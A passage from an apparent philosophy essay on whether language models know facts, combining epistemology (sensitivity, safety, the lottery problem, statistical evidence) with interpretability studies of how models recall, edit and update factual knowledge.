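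On the other reading, Malabo was the capital until October 2025, when the decree came three months early. The model's weights were already fixed, so in November it would still have answered "Malabo", wrongly. On this reading, its state isn't sensitive. The real decree has since made that answer wrong, and the model will keep giving it unless it gets newer information.

Sensitivity concerns the possibilities closest to what actually happened. In November 2025, an early decree moving the capital was a much closer possibility than Bata having been the capital since 1968. The government had planned the move since 2008 and had been building the new city since 2011, whereas a capital in Bata would have required more than half a century of different history. On Nozick's conditions, then, the model didn't know that Malabo was the capital, although its answer was true and came from good sources.

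This verdict is harsh, because it applies to people too. A geography teacher who had missed the news that autumn would have made the same mistake. If we always imagine the latest possible change, nobody who relies on memory knows the capital of France, since they would still believe it was Paris if the government had moved it last night. Safety gives more plausible results. France could not easily have moved its capital last night, so a belief about Paris is safe, while a belief about Malabo in late 2025 was not. A model could have learned both from equally good text and know only the first.

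Storing a date with the fact would also help. "Malabo was the capital in June 2025" is still true, and no later decree can change that, so a model that had stored the date would still be correct.

The method also matters, because Nozick's revised conditions hold it fixed, and recalling a capital is a different method from looking it up. A model that searched the web would probably have found the decree. It might still have had trouble, because the decree gave state bodies a year to relocate, and the Government of Equatorial Guinea's *El Gobierno impulsa el traslado progresivo de la Administración Central del Estado* describes moving them in stages. During that year, some web pages would have correctly placed parts of the government in Malabo.

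### Inherited constraint and live correction

Reynolds (2026) makes a similar distinction in *Grounding Without Corrective Control*. He assesses an "arrangement", meaning a model together with any prompts, records, tools and human reviewers that can affect a particular answer. He calls an answer answerable to a fact to the extent that a mismatch between them can affect what the arrangement produces or accepts.

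An answer's answerability to the facts is derivative when it comes from corrections people made in the past, for example to atlases and encyclopedias, that shaped the model through training. It is live when a new mismatch between the answer and the facts can still lead to a change in the answer. In November 2025, the model's answer about Malabo had only derivative answerability.

A model doesn't get derivative answerability just by learning from human text. Reynolds gives the example of a model trained on propaganda that people had corrected to fit the party line. If the facts had been different, the text might well have been the same, so a belief the model took from it can fail Nozick's condition even on the first reading.

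Post-training can also correct a model towards different things. Raters who reward answers they like correct it towards their approval, while developers who reward programs that pass a set of tests correct it towards a more independent standard. The tests correct the model only while training lasts. Reynolds points out that training with a checker can teach a model arithmetic but can't help it judge a figure published today. A user's correction in conversation likewise lasts only for that conversation, unless the software saves it and loads it next time.

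An arrangement that can detect and repair new errors has what Reynolds calls corrective control. He gives five conditions for it. For a question about the capital of Equatorial Guinea they would be roughly these:

1. Current information about the capital reaches the arrangement.
2. The arrangement can register that this information conflicts with "Malabo".
3. Whatever does the checking doesn't just repeat the original mistake, as a second copy of the same model would.
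4. The conflict is specific enough to show what needs to change.
5. The answer changes for the better, and in time.

The conditions must all hold at once. In one of his examples, a separate monitor correctly warns that a thermometer has drifted, but everybody ignores the warning. Only the fifth condition fails, and nothing gets corrected.

Reynolds expects each addition to a model to help with some tasks and not others.

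| Addition | What it supplies | Where errors should remain |
|---|---|---|
| Asking several times and taking the commonest answer | Consistency | Wherever the model is consistently wrong |
| Search | Current records | Questions that need a measurement or an experiment |
| Code execution | Results and error messages that the model can use to revise its work | Wrong choice of tool, or tests that miss the real goal |
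| Images and sensors | Perception of the present scene | Calibrated measurement and practical correction |

Asking the model from summer 2025 ten times would probably produce "Malabo" ten times. Search would help, but a camera wouldn't.

Reynolds has not yet tested these predictions on real systems. He proposes an experiment with two sets of medical questions, one that clinical guidelines can answer and one that needs a current measurement from the patient. He expects search to help mainly with the first set and a measuring tool mainly with the second. In another proposed experiment, he expects a separately trained checker to correct more of a model's errors than an equally accurate one from the same model family. So far he has tried his analysis only on simulated data, which can show that the analysis would detect the pattern he predicts, but not that real systems have it.

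Some earlier findings fit Reynolds's account. A model trained only on sequences of moves in the board game Othello developed an internal record of the board, and altering the record affected its output. Reynolds treats this as the best case for inherited constraint, because the moves determine the position, whereas ordinary text leaves out most of the world. Other researchers found that search reduced hallucination in conversation, and that models with image input still described objects that weren't in the picture. Reynolds knew of these findings when he wrote, so they don't count as successful predictions. He also admits that a simpler theory, on which an addition helps whenever it supplies relevant information, would predict the same result for the medical questions. The basic distinction follows from the weights staying fixed after training, so it doesn't depend on any of these results.

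### How a model recalls a fact

On the functionalist account, a state must also guide what the model does, so it matters how a stored fact becomes an answer. Each layer of a typical language model has attention heads, which carry information from one position in the text to another, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which works on each position separately. *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features* (2026) gives an idealised example in which MLPs at the word "Jordan" combine features and recall a fact, and an attention head then carries the fact to the end of the sentence.

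That picture goes back to work on much older models. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, studied GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion weights. Given "The Space Needle is in downtown", a model of this kind should continue with "Seattle". They ran each sentence three times:

1. They ran it normally and recorded the activations.
2. They added noise to the numbers for "Space Needle", which made "Seattle" less likely.
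3. They added the noise again, but put back the original activations at one position in one layer.

The effect of the restored activations is then

P("Seattle" with noise and restoration) − P("Seattle" with noise)

Across 1,000 factual statements, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring layer 15 at the last token of the subject's name brought back 8.7 points. Restoring only the MLPs' contribution at that token brought back up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. The researchers concluded that MLPs in the middle layers recall facts about a subject as the model processes its name.

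Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, worked out how the fact gets from there to the answer. They used about 1,200 sentences for each of two models, GPT-2 and the larger GPT-J. In a sentence such as "Beats Music is owned by", recall had three steps:

1. The early layers, mainly their MLPs, loaded many facts about the subject onto the last token of its name.
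2. Information about the relation, in this case ownership, moved to the last token of the sentence.
3. Attention heads used the relation to pick out the right fact, "Apple", from those loaded onto the subject.

To find the order in which information reaches the end of the sentence, Geva and colleagues blocked information from particular words. Blocking the subject in the middle and upper layers reduced the probability of the right answer by up to 60%. Blocking the other words in earlier layers reduced it by 35–45%. In about 70% of predictions, they observed attention heads extracting the answer.

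The first step produces more information than the model needs to complete the sentence. When the researchers translated GPT-2's activations for "Iron Man" into words, the most likely words included "Marvel", "armor" and "Stark". The same activations could therefore help answer several questions about Iron Man, which is a modest form of the flexibility that a thermostat lacks.

### What later studies revised

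Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, re-examined the first step in two newer models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, using 2,000 prompts for each, such as "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is". They froze the activations for "Angela Merkel" at successive layers to find the earliest layer at which the model could still answer "German". Then they replaced the activations in some of the remaining layers with those for Bill Gates to see which layers the model didn't need.

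On average, the representation of the name was ready after layer 4.6 of 32 in Llama and layer 8.0 of 36 in Qwen. No single layer was enough, and the average fact needed about six steps in Llama and eight in Qwen, counting the initial conversion of the name into numbers. Llama could skip at least one layer along the way in 33% of cases, and Qwen in 79%. For more than 80% of facts in both models, Hochman and colleagues also found a second route, usually longer and deeper, that produced the same answer. They describe the common view that specific MLP layers store facts as "simplistic and misleading".

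The researchers found the second routes only by intervening on the models, and they don't know whether the models use these routes in ordinary operation. The routes may be leftovers from training.

Models also differ in how they recall facts. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) found that Llama models depend on MLPs for recall while Qwen models depend on early attention layers, and that nothing obvious about their design explains the difference. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) found the older pattern even in LLaDA-8B and Dream-v0-7B, which fill in masked words instead of writing strictly from left to right. Their recall also depended on early and middle MLPs at the end of the subject's name. *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* (2026) found that a few neurons in the early layers often give access to facts about a particular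 person or thing.

For a functionalist, what matters is what a state does, so a fact need not be stored in one place. But redundancy makes interventions harder to interpret. If researchers disable one route to a fact and the model still gives the same answer, they can't conclude that it never used that route, because a second one may have taken over. The result is clearer when the intervention changes the model's behavior. Millière and Buckner cite a case from grammar in which erasing information about singular and plural made a model worse at choosing verbs.

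### Rewriting a stored fact

Meng and colleagues also tried to change facts by altering the weights. Their method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), treats part of an MLP as a memory that stores pairs of keys and values. The key is a pattern of activations that stands for the subject, such as the Space Needle. The value is the output that the MLP produces in response. To move the Space Needle to Paris, they first found a value *v* that made the model answer "Paris". Then they changed the MLP's table of weights, *W*, so that the key *k* led to *v*:

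*W*′ = *W* + Λ(*C*⁻¹*k*)ᵀ

Here *C* summarises the keys that occur in ordinary text, which helps keep the change from disturbing other memories. Λ is the difference between the desired value *v* and the value *W* already gave for *k*, scaled so that *W*′*k* = *v*.

On a test of 10,000 edits, GPT-2 XL gave the desired answer 22.2% of the time before editing and 99.8% afterwards. Meng and colleagues took such results to support their view of where the model stores facts. But a successful edit at one layer doesn't show that the fact was stored there. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) found that the best layers to edit are often not those where tracing locates the fact. Hochman and colleagues suggest that an edit works by changing a stage that recall has to pass through.

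Editing a model can change its answers without making them track the truth. A model edited to place the Space Needle in Paris would do so wherever the tower stood, because a researcher chose Paris. Even if the edited answer happened to be true, it would resemble the belief of Nozick's man in the tank, whose scientists could as easily have given him a different one. But if an editor read the decree about Ciudad de la Paz and changed the model's answer for that reason, the answer would depend on the fact through the editor.

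Editing a fact in a model also tends not to change the model's answers about what follows from that fact. A person who came to believe that the Space Needle was in Paris would expect to see it from the Eiffel Tower and would stop looking for it in Seattle. Part of the test of ROME was much less demanding, and checked whether the model gave the new answer to a reworded question and left an unrelated fact unchanged. Slocum and colleagues did test such consequences, and edits to the weights did poorly.

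The key-value picture suggests one reason. The edit changes what the model retrieves when it processes "Space Needle", but a question about famous towers in Paris starts from a different key. The edited model may then have information that controls one kind of answer and little else, which makes it more like the thermostat.

### Information that a model fails to use

Nozick's fourth condition requires that someone would still believe the truth if circumstances were slightly different. Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) in effect tested this in *HACK* by changing the prompt but not the facts. They gave Mistral-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B questions from two quiz collections, TriviaQA and Natural Questions, and counted a model as knowing an answer if it was right six times out of six. By this standard, the models knew about 66% of the answers in TriviaQA and 31% in Natural Questions.

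Simhi and colleagues then asked the known questions again with different introductions. Some told the model to be accurate, some were in the voice of a nervous user, and some contained typing errors and a story about two students who only needed to pass a test. The models now answered 4–6% of the known questions wrongly on TriviaQA and 7–14% on Natural Questions, depending on the model and the introduction. For example, Llama had correctly named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but it answered "Arctic fox" after being told to be truthful and meticulously accurate.

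The introductions may not have caused all of these errors. The second round gave the model only one worked example, compared with three in the first, so the model had less guidance about how to answer. But in a real conversation a user may provide no examples, and the fact about Greenland is the same in every case.

The model may also have retained the right answer in some form but failed to produce it. Simhi and colleagues shifted the models' activations in a direction associated with correct answers. On TriviaQA, this corrected 13–21% of the errors on known questions, compared with 5–7% on questions the models had always got wrong. The difference suggests that the models retained some of the information. But most of the errors remained, so the experiment doesn't show that they retained it in every case.

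Gekhman and colleagues give an example of a model whose activations contain information missing from its answers. They asked Gemma-2-9B which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus made by Volvo Buses. BMW makes an engine also called the B58, and the model gave "BMW" a probability of 0.76. It never produced "Volvo Buses" in 1,000 attempts, but a probe reading its activations ranked that answer first.

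When the researchers showed the model an answer and asked whether it was true, it gave "Volvo Buses" a score of 0.98, far higher than the probability of writing it, but it gave the wrong answer, "BMW Group", the same score. Across all the models and types of question, these scores distinguished right answers from wrong ones better than the probabilities of writing them did. A model can therefore use a fact to judge answers even when it can't use that fact to produce them.

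The probe can do better still when researchers act on information that the model carries but doesn't use itself. When they used the probe to choose among 1,000 answers to each question, average accuracy rose from 21.2% to 23.7%. When they added the correct answer to the list wherever the model had failed to produce it, accuracy reached 32.0%. If knowledge has to be available to guide the knower's own actions, the probe's success isn't enough to show that the model knows the answers.

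Calderon and colleagues suggest, more hopefully, that what looks like hidden knowledge may be ordinary knowledge that the model can reach only in the right context. They found that popularity affects recall much more than storage. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 99.5% of facts from the most-read fifth of their Wikipedia pages and 94.5% from the least-read fifth. It could directly recall 84.6% of the popular facts it had encoded, but only 63.3% of the rare ones.

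Recall also depends on the direction of the question. GPT-5 directly recalled 82.9% of encoded facts when the question ran in the same direction as the source text, and 74% when it ran the other way. But when the questions were multiple-choice, the reverse direction was no harder for most of the models. As with the bus, a model could recognise an answer that it couldn't produce.

Intermediate reasoning often helps a language model recall facts it would otherwise fail to retrieve, even when the question doesn't seem to need reasoning. *Thinking to Recall* (2026) gives two reasons. Writing more tokens gives the model more computation to use, whatever the tokens mean. Writing down related facts also makes the right one easier to retrieve, much as thinking about an old classroom may bring back a teacher's name. The reasoning need not contain evidence for the answer in either case, and may only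 help the model retrieve what it had already stored.

A functionalist could reasonably say that a fact a model can recall after some reasoning is available to guide its actions. The Greenland answer is also available, but its availability depends too much on how someone phrases the request. An answer that never appears in 1,000 attempts can guide very few of the model's actions, unless some other prompt brings it out.

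### Recognising a name

Some internal states seem to track whether the model has anything to recall. *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024) used sparse autoencoders, which are auxiliary networks that separate a model's activations into simpler features. It found that some of these features distinguish people, films and other things the model recognises from those it doesn't.

By strengthening these features, the researchers could make the model refuse questions about things it knew, or invent details about unknown things when it would otherwise have refused. They had found the features in a base model, but the features also controlled refusals in the chat model trained from it, so post-training seems to have repurposed an existing mechanism. The features also disrupted the attention heads that normally carry facts about the subject to the end of the sentence, the last of the three steps that Geva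 and colleagues described. A similar mechanism made Anthropic's assistant decline to answer a question about Michael Batkin.

However, a model can recognise a name without having the answer, just as someone can recognise the name of a chess player without knowing where she was born. The signal also does not show when a fact has gone out of date. "Equatorial Guinea" was as familiar to the model on 3 January 2026 as it had been on New Year's Day, so a recognition feature would not have stopped it from answering "Malabo".

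### New evidence in the prompt

A model can learn that a capital has moved if the news appears in its prompt, whether a user pastes it there or a search tool finds it. The live correction that Reynolds describes then depends on how the model responds to evidence. Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025), in *From Evidence to Belief*, tested this with GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, both now old models. They compared the models with some basic requirements of Bayesian epistemology, which treats belief as a degree of confidence. If *H* is a hypothesis and *E* is a piece of evidence, then

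- *E* supports *H* when P(*H* | *E*) > P(*H*);
- *E* counts against *H* when P(*H* | *E*) < P(*H*);
- *E* is irrelevant to *H* when P(*H* | *E*) = P(*H*).

The researchers asked the models each question with no passage, with a true passage, and with passages they had altered or swapped. The models gave an answer and their confidence in it. On school science questions, average confidence and the share of correct answers were as follows.

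| Passage | GPT-3.5: confidence | GPT-3.5: correct | GPT-4o: confidence | GPT-4o: correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.1% | 67.0% | 92.5% | 73.0% |
| True | 94.3% | 84.1% | 98.6% | 91.5% |
| Conflicting with the truth | 82.7% | 57.2% | 87.5% | 67.5% |
| True, with conflicting sentences added | 94.5% | 84.7% | 97.7% | 90.5% |
| Irrelevant | 71.4% | 53.0% | 86.1% | 70.0% |

True passages raised both confidence and accuracy, as they should. Irrelevant passages lowered confidence, though they should not have affected it, and GPT-3.5 also gave many more wrong answers. Conflicting passages lowered accuracy, but only GPT-4o became significantly less confident. The worst case was in arithmetic, where Kim and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 incorrect working and its accuracy fell from 7.8% to 2.3% while its confidence rose from 74% to 93%.

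These results are weaker evidence than they seem that the models break the rules of probability. The rules apply to confidence in the same hypothesis before and after evidence arrives, but each model stated its confidence in whatever answer it had just given. If incorrect working led GPT-3.5 to change its answer from 12 to 15, the two figures concern different hypotheses. Greater confidence in 15 might then be reasonable if the model had reason to trust the passage. A better test would fix the answer and ask the model how likely it was with and without the passage.

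The study also shows why live correction is difficult. For the model trained in the summer of 2025, an accurate report that the capital is now Ciudad de la Paz would conflict with what it had learned, just as a false report would. If the model always trusted its training, or always trusted the passage, it would treat the two reports alike. To follow the fact when it changes, the model has to judge the source, the date and how likely such a change is. Kim and colleagues found that the models stated more confidence when a passage came from a reputable source or reported recent work, though their answers weren't always more accurate.

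## Can statistical patterns justify a belief?

In a fair lottery with a million tickets and one winner, each ticket has a 0.999999 probability of losing. Most philosophers say that a ticket's owner still doesn't know, before the draw, that it will lose. Yet they allow that she can learn the result from a newspaper that gets one report in a thousand wrong. If the paper correctly reports that ticket 482,917 won, she knows that it won, although the probability that the report is right is only 0.999.

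This is the lottery problem, which the philosopher Gilbert Harman raised in 1968. Ochoa Echeverria (2024), in *Lotteries and the Roads to Knowledge Failure*, explains why it matters beyond lotteries. People believe they know that a shop is open when a neighbour has told them so, or that a colleague is called Peter when they remember meeting him. Neighbours and memories are wrong much more often than one time in a million. If the ticket owner's evidence isn't good enough for knowledge, it is hard to see how a neighbour's word or a memory could be.

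A reader who knows the odds and then reads the newspaper has two pieces of evidence that ticket 54 lost. Before she opens the paper, the chance that 54 won is one in a million. Suppose that when the paper misprints the winning number, it is equally likely to print any of the others. Then after she reads that 482,917 won, the chance that 54 won falls to about one in a billion, because the paper would have had to misprint 54 as exactly 482,917. The puzzle is therefore clearest if we compare her belief that 482,917 won with her earlier belief that 54 would lose.

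Dretske, who held that information requires a probability of 1, could deny that she knows either. Most philosophers want to say that people gain knowledge from newspapers, so they need something other than high probability to distinguish the two beliefs.

A related paradox, which Henry Kyburg presented in 1961, is about justification. If a probability of 0.999999 justifies her in believing that ticket 1 will lose, it does the same for ticket 2 and for every other ticket. If she is also justified in believing all these things together, she is justified in believing that no ticket will win, although she knows that one will. The probability that a whole batch of *n* tickets will lose is

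P(tickets 1 to *n* all lose) = 1 − *n* / 1,000,000

This probability falls to one half at 500,000 tickets and to zero at a million. One response is to deny that the odds justify any of these beliefs. Another is to reject the principle that individually justified beliefs are always justified together. Ochoa Echeverria argues that this principle is false anyway.

### The gatecrashers

Courts have a similar problem. The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen imagined a rodeo with 1,000 spectators, of whom 499 had paid and 501 had climbed over the fence. The organisers issued no tickets, so nobody can tell who paid. They sue one spectator, John Doe. In a civil case the claim usually has to be more likely than not, and the probability that Doe climbed the fence is 0.501. Yet hardly anyone thinks he should lose. If he did, the organisers could win the same case against all 1,000 spectators, including the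 499 who had paid.

Many people would still think it wrong to find against Doe if just ten spectators had paid, which would raise the probability from 0.501 to 0.99. Yet courts rely on eyewitnesses who are much less reliable than that. Ochoa Echeverria compares a claim that a base rate makes 0.9 likely with one that rests on an eyewitness whose reliability is about 0.7. Courts would normally hold someone liable on the eyewitness's word but not on the base rate alone.

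Judith Jarvis Thomson argued in 1986 that a court needs individualised evidence, which has an appropriate causal connection with the particular fact in dispute. If Doe was on the fence and a witness says she saw him there, his being there caused her to say so. The number of people who didn't pay has no such connection with what Doe did. A verdict based on that number might be true, but Thomson thought the jury would be right only by luck.

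Like Goldman's causal theory of knowledge, this proposal depends on what counts as "appropriate". If Doe did climb the fence, he helped to cause the figure that the organisers are using against him. Thomson has to exclude this causal connection without excluding the witness's. One might say that Doe's own conduct makes almost no difference to the figure. In the version with ten paying spectators, there would have been eleven if he had paid, and the case against him would have looked the same.

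### What the odds leave out

David Enoch, Levi Spectre and Talia Fisher argued in 2012 that bare statistical evidence fails because beliefs based on it aren't sensitive, meaning that people would hold them even if they were false. If ticket 54 had been going to win, its owner, knowing the same odds, would still have believed that it would lose. But if ticket 482,917 hadn't won, the newspaper would almost certainly have printed another number.

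Enoch and his colleagues want sensitive evidence because of its effect on incentives, and they don't think courts should care about knowledge for its own sake. If courts decided cases by proportions, someone arriving at the rodeo would have less reason to pay, because paying would hardly affect his chance of losing in court.

Sensitivity is too strict to be a general requirement for knowledge. In an example from Jonathan Vogel, someone leaves ice cubes outside in an open glass on a very hot day. Hours later, indoors, she knows that they have melted. But if they somehow hadn't melted, she would still believe they had, because she hasn't looked.

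Martin Smith's explanation handles the ice better. On his account, evidence *E* gives normic support to a claim *P* when

a situation in which *E* is true and *P* is false would need more explanation than one in which both are true.

If ticket 54 wins, no special explanation is needed, since some ticket had to win. If the newspaper prints the wrong number, there must be an explanation, such as a typing error or a hoax, just as there would have to be if ice stayed frozen in the sun. Smith holds that a belief is justified only if it has normic support, meaning that if it were false despite the evidence, that would need explaining. The ticket owner is therefore not justified in believing that she will lose, however large the lottery, though she can be justified in believing that she will very probably lose.

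It is less clear how Smith's account applies to sources that are often wrong. If a newspaper is wrong every other day, nobody would look for a special explanation for today's error. A newspaper could also have a computer that picks one report in a thousand at random and reverses it. The newspaper could still be very accurate, but a false report would need no more explanation than a winning lottery ticket. Smith would presumably have to say that its readers aren't justified in believing its reports, just as ticket owners aren't justified in believing their tickets will lose, and that may be right.

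Ochoa Echeverria finds only Smith's account suitable among the leading ones that deny justification to the ticket owner without appealing to probability. She argues that accounts based on probability also remain possible. Sharon Ryan's, for instance, denies justification because the beliefs about the tickets belong to a set in which one is false and nobody can say which. Ryan would have to explain why this doesn't also apply to a newspaper's last thousand reports, if readers know that one was false.

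John Hawthorne and Duncan Pritchard take a third view, that the ticket owner's belief is justified, and true if she loses, but still isn't knowledge. If they are right, the lottery is a counterexample to the justified true belief analysis, as Gettier's stories are, but it involves no false assumption like Smith's about who would get the job.

On this view she has justification, so something else has to explain why she doesn't know. Pritchard says her belief is unsafe because she could easily have been wrong. Only a few numbered balls would have to fall differently for her ticket to win. Ochoa Echeverria replies that a lottery might select its winner by a process that would give a different result only in a world very unlike ours. The belief that a ticket had lost would then be safe, but someone who knew only the odds still wouldn't know that it had lost.

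### What people say about lottery tickets

Ebert, Martin Smith and Durbach (2018), in *Lottery judgments*, asked people recruited online about Harry, who believes that his lottery ticket has lost. In one of their two surveys, Harry has missed the announcement of the result and knows only the chance of winning, but his ticket has in fact lost. The participants said whether Harry was justified in believing that it had lost and whether he knew it.

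| Chance of winning | "Justified" | "Knows" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 82% | 14% |
| 1 in 14 million | 89% | 16% |
| 1 in 100 million | 89% | 17% |
| 1 in 100 million, because the Mafia has rigged the draw | 92% | 24% |
| 1 in 10⁸⁰ | 97% | 17% |

The number 10⁸⁰ is roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe. Even at those odds, hardly more people said that Harry knew he had lost than when the chance was one in 10,000, though significantly more said that he was justified. The Mafia story increased the share who said he knew, although the odds were the same as in the row above. An explanation of why the ticket would lose seems to influence judgments of knowledge more than longer odds do.

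The other survey asked only about justification. When Harry knew only the odds, 83% said he was justified, compared with 96% when he had seen the winning numbers on the evening news. In a third version, he saw the news, then saw a programme about a presenter who had once read out the wrong numbers, and learned that the chance of this was one in a million. The share fell to 89%. Thinking about the error rate of a news report seemed to make people treat it a little more like lottery odds.

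These answers fit the third view best, since most people said that the belief was justified but wasn't knowledge. A defender of Smith's view could say that people confuse "his ticket has lost" with "his ticket has very probably lost". To test this, the researchers first asked some participants about the weaker claim, so that they would notice the difference, but this had no significant effect on their answers about the stronger one. Still, the survey doesn't refute philosophers who deny justification in these cases, because they have rarely said that their view is common sense. Ebert and colleagues also didn't ask whether Harry knew he had lost after watching the news, so they tested only half of the lottery problem.

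Mock jurors seem more willing to rely on odds. In 1992 the psychologist Gary Wells found that they were reluctant to hold someone liable on statistics alone, but in a later experiment on civil cases, most did so when the probability was 99.9%, though not when it was 80%.

### Two meanings of "statistical"

The lottery seems to support a quick argument against knowledge in language models:

1. Nobody can know something from bare statistics.
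2. A language model has nothing but statistics.
3. Therefore a language model can't know anything.

In the first premise, "statistics" means evidence about how often something is true of the members of a group. The second premise is plausible only if the word refers to how a mechanism came about. Training adjusted the model's weights in response to which words tended to follow which. But a mechanism can learn from frequencies without using them as evidence. For example, a child learns to recognise faces by seeing many of them, but when she recognises her grandmother at the door, she doesn't reason that most people who look like this are her grandmother.

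A person can also have bare statistical evidence without having learned from frequencies. For example, someone can work out the odds of a lottery from its rules without having seen any draws.

Training text can provide both kinds of statistics about the same question. Suppose that 900 of the 1,000 web pages that mention a writer's birthplace say she was born in Sweden, and that 90% of people with her surname were born there. Either pattern could lead a model to answer "Sweden". But the first consists of reports about her, which may go back through biographies and public records to her birth. The second consists of facts about other people, so it is the same sort of evidence as the proportion of gatecrashers at the rodeo.

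The number of pages can still be misleading, because many of them may have copied a single encyclopedia. But one page by a careful biographer can be enough for a human reader, just as one newspaper report was enough for the ticket owner. This evidence is individualised because of where the reports come from, which can't be determined by counting them.

### Recalling a birthplace or guessing it

A model that completes "Astrid Lindgren was born in" with "Sweden" may have learned something about the author of *Pippi Longstocking*, or only that people with names like hers usually come from Sweden. The answer is correct either way, so counting correct answers doesn't show which of these the model learned.

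Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024), in *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, developed a way to separate such cases. They applied it to GPT-2 XL and two versions of Llama 2, all now old models. They first checked whether the model had completed a fact at all, for example by naming a place when the sentence called for one. They then checked whether the answer was stable, meaning it was among the model's three most likely answers for at least five rewordings of the sentence. Finally, they looked for shortcuts, such as a name that sounds Korean or a phrase that often leads to "London" no matter who the sentence is about.

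Saynova and colleagues collected answers that relied on a shortcut by using invented people, whose birthplaces a model can't have learned. If the model gives a stable answer for a made-up Korean name, it must be relying on something other than memory of that person. For examples of exact recall, they chose correct, stable answers about subjects popular enough for the model to have memorised the fact, and removed any in which they detected a shortcut.

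They then blocked the flow of information from the subject's name to the end of the sentence and measured how much less likely the model's answer became. The figures for GPT-2 XL are approximate.

| Type of completion | What identifies it | Largest fall when the name is blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Exact recall | Stable, correct, with no shortcut detected | 80% |
| Shortcut | Stable, but about an invented person | Little or none |
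| Guesswork | A suitable kind of answer, but unstable | 40% |
| Ordinary text | Not a fact of this kind | 7% |

The researchers also repeated the tracing experiments of Meng and colleagues, which restore activations to find which parts of a model matter. The middle-layer MLPs at the end of the subject's name were clearly decisive only for exact recall. For guesses, much of the effect came from late layers at the end of the sentence. A small classifier given the tracing results could tell the four types apart 72–78% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 25% by chance. The models processed the four types differently, even though statistical training was behind all of them.

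This also affects how to read the earlier experiments. Meng and colleagues based their account of recall on 1,209 statements that GPT-2 XL completed correctly. Saynova and colleagues found that the model probably relied on shortcuts for 510 of these, and that 365 were about subjects so obscure that it probably hadn't memorised them. When they mixed roughly equal numbers of recalled facts, shortcuts and guesses, the averages looked like the original result, although two-thirds of the mixture wasn't exact recall. An average over correct answers can therefore make a model appear to be recalling facts when it is partly guessing.

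The study can't show which route a model takes for Lindgren herself. The shortcut examples all involve invented people and the recall examples involve well-known subjects, so some of the differences may come from how familiar the names were. The shortcut group also combined names with phrases that favour a certain answer, so an average over both may not describe guesses from names alone. The researchers acknowledge that their filters missed some shortcuts. With a real Swedish author, memory and her name would both lead to "Sweden", and a model might use both.

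Still, the theories about lotteries distinguish the two routes. If a model answers from the surname alone, its answer isn't sensitive, because it would still have answered "Sweden" if Lindgren had been born in Norway and later acquired the same surname. An error also wouldn't need any special explanation, because many people with Swedish surnames were born in Minnesota. Lindgren's surname is an especially poor guide to her birthplace, since she was born Astrid Ericsson and took the name Lindgren from her husband.

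If the model recalls what biographers wrote, its answer has the causal connection that Thomson asked for. The answer is probably also sensitive, at least to where Lindgren was born, because biographies would have said Norway if she had been born there. A wrong answer would mean that the biographers were mistaken or that training had garbled what they wrote. On Smith's account, the model's recall supports the belief only if such errors call for an explanation. If a model often garbles birthplaces, one more mistake hardly calls for one. Applying Smith's test to a model therefore requires some idea of how reliable its recall is, which studies of calibration and of facts that appear only once in the training text also try to establish.

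A model that has only the surname could be justified in the weaker belief that Lindgren was probably born in Sweden. In the survey about Harry's ticket, 94% of people accepted the corresponding claim that he was justified in thinking he had very probably lost. The model goes wrong when it answers "Sweden" with the same confidence for someone it has read about and for someone whose name merely sounds Swedish.

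### Are perception and induction statistical too?

Someone might defend language models by pointing out that human perception also depends on statistics. Light usually comes from above, and the visual system relies on this to interpret shading. A round patch tends to look like a bump if it is lighter at the top and like a hollow if it is lighter at the bottom. People who see a bump this way normally know that it is there, so a mechanism shaped by frequencies can produce knowledge.

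This is a good reply to the quick argument, but it doesn't justify every answer a model gives. When someone looks at a bump, the light reaching her eyes comes from that bump and would have been different if the surface had been flat. The general assumption about light only helps her interpret it. When a model recalls a birthplace, the text it learned from plays a similar role, although the model received it long before the question. When a model guesses a birthplace from a surname, it has only the general assumption and nothing from the individual case. This is more like deciding that a patch is a bump without looking, because most patches on the wall are bumps.

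Induction is a harder case because the frequencies themselves are the evidence. Every piece of copper that anyone has properly tested conducts electricity, so an electrician knows that the copper wire in her hand does too. She has no individualised evidence about this wire, and if it didn't conduct, she would still believe that it did until she tested it. Thomson's requirement and the sensitivity condition both seem to rule out her knowledge, which is a reason to doubt that either is necessary for all knowledge, even if a court should insist on it.

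Smith's account explains the difference between the wire and the lottery ticket. A copper wire that didn't conduct would need an explanation, such as a hidden break, but a winning ticket wouldn't, because the lottery guarantees a winner. Inductive evidence that includes regular exceptions is more like the lottery. If 94 swans in every hundred are white, nobody knows on that basis alone that the next one will be white, just as nobody knew the colour of Dretske's ball.

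A model that has learned from text that copper conducts electricity might therefore know that a particular copper wire does, without having read anything about that wire. But the comparison with induction shows only that relying on frequencies doesn't by itself rule out knowledge. A sceptic can accept that and still argue that the model has no beliefs, or that training hasn't made it respond to evidence in the right way. David Hume's question about what justifies induction is also unanswered, but it is as much a problem for people as for models.

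### A proof and where it came from

In mathematics, it is easier to separate how someone arrives at a belief from what supports it. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach called these the context of discovery and the context of justification. The mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan credited a goddess with some of his formulas, but mathematicians accept them because they have been proved.

A recent example concerns the local smoothing conjecture, which Christopher Sogge proposed in 1991. It implies that when waves come to a focus, extremely strong focusing can last only a short time, so the effect is much milder at a typical moment than at the worst one. Larry Guth, Hong Wang and Ruixiang Zhang proved the two-dimensional case in 2019. On October 18, 2026, an OpenAI model produced a proof for every dimension, which depends on a newly constructed auxiliary equation. By the next day OpenAI also had a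 version in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破，涉及数学猜想、计算机算法及千禧年难题* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, gives these dates and reports that both versions are public.

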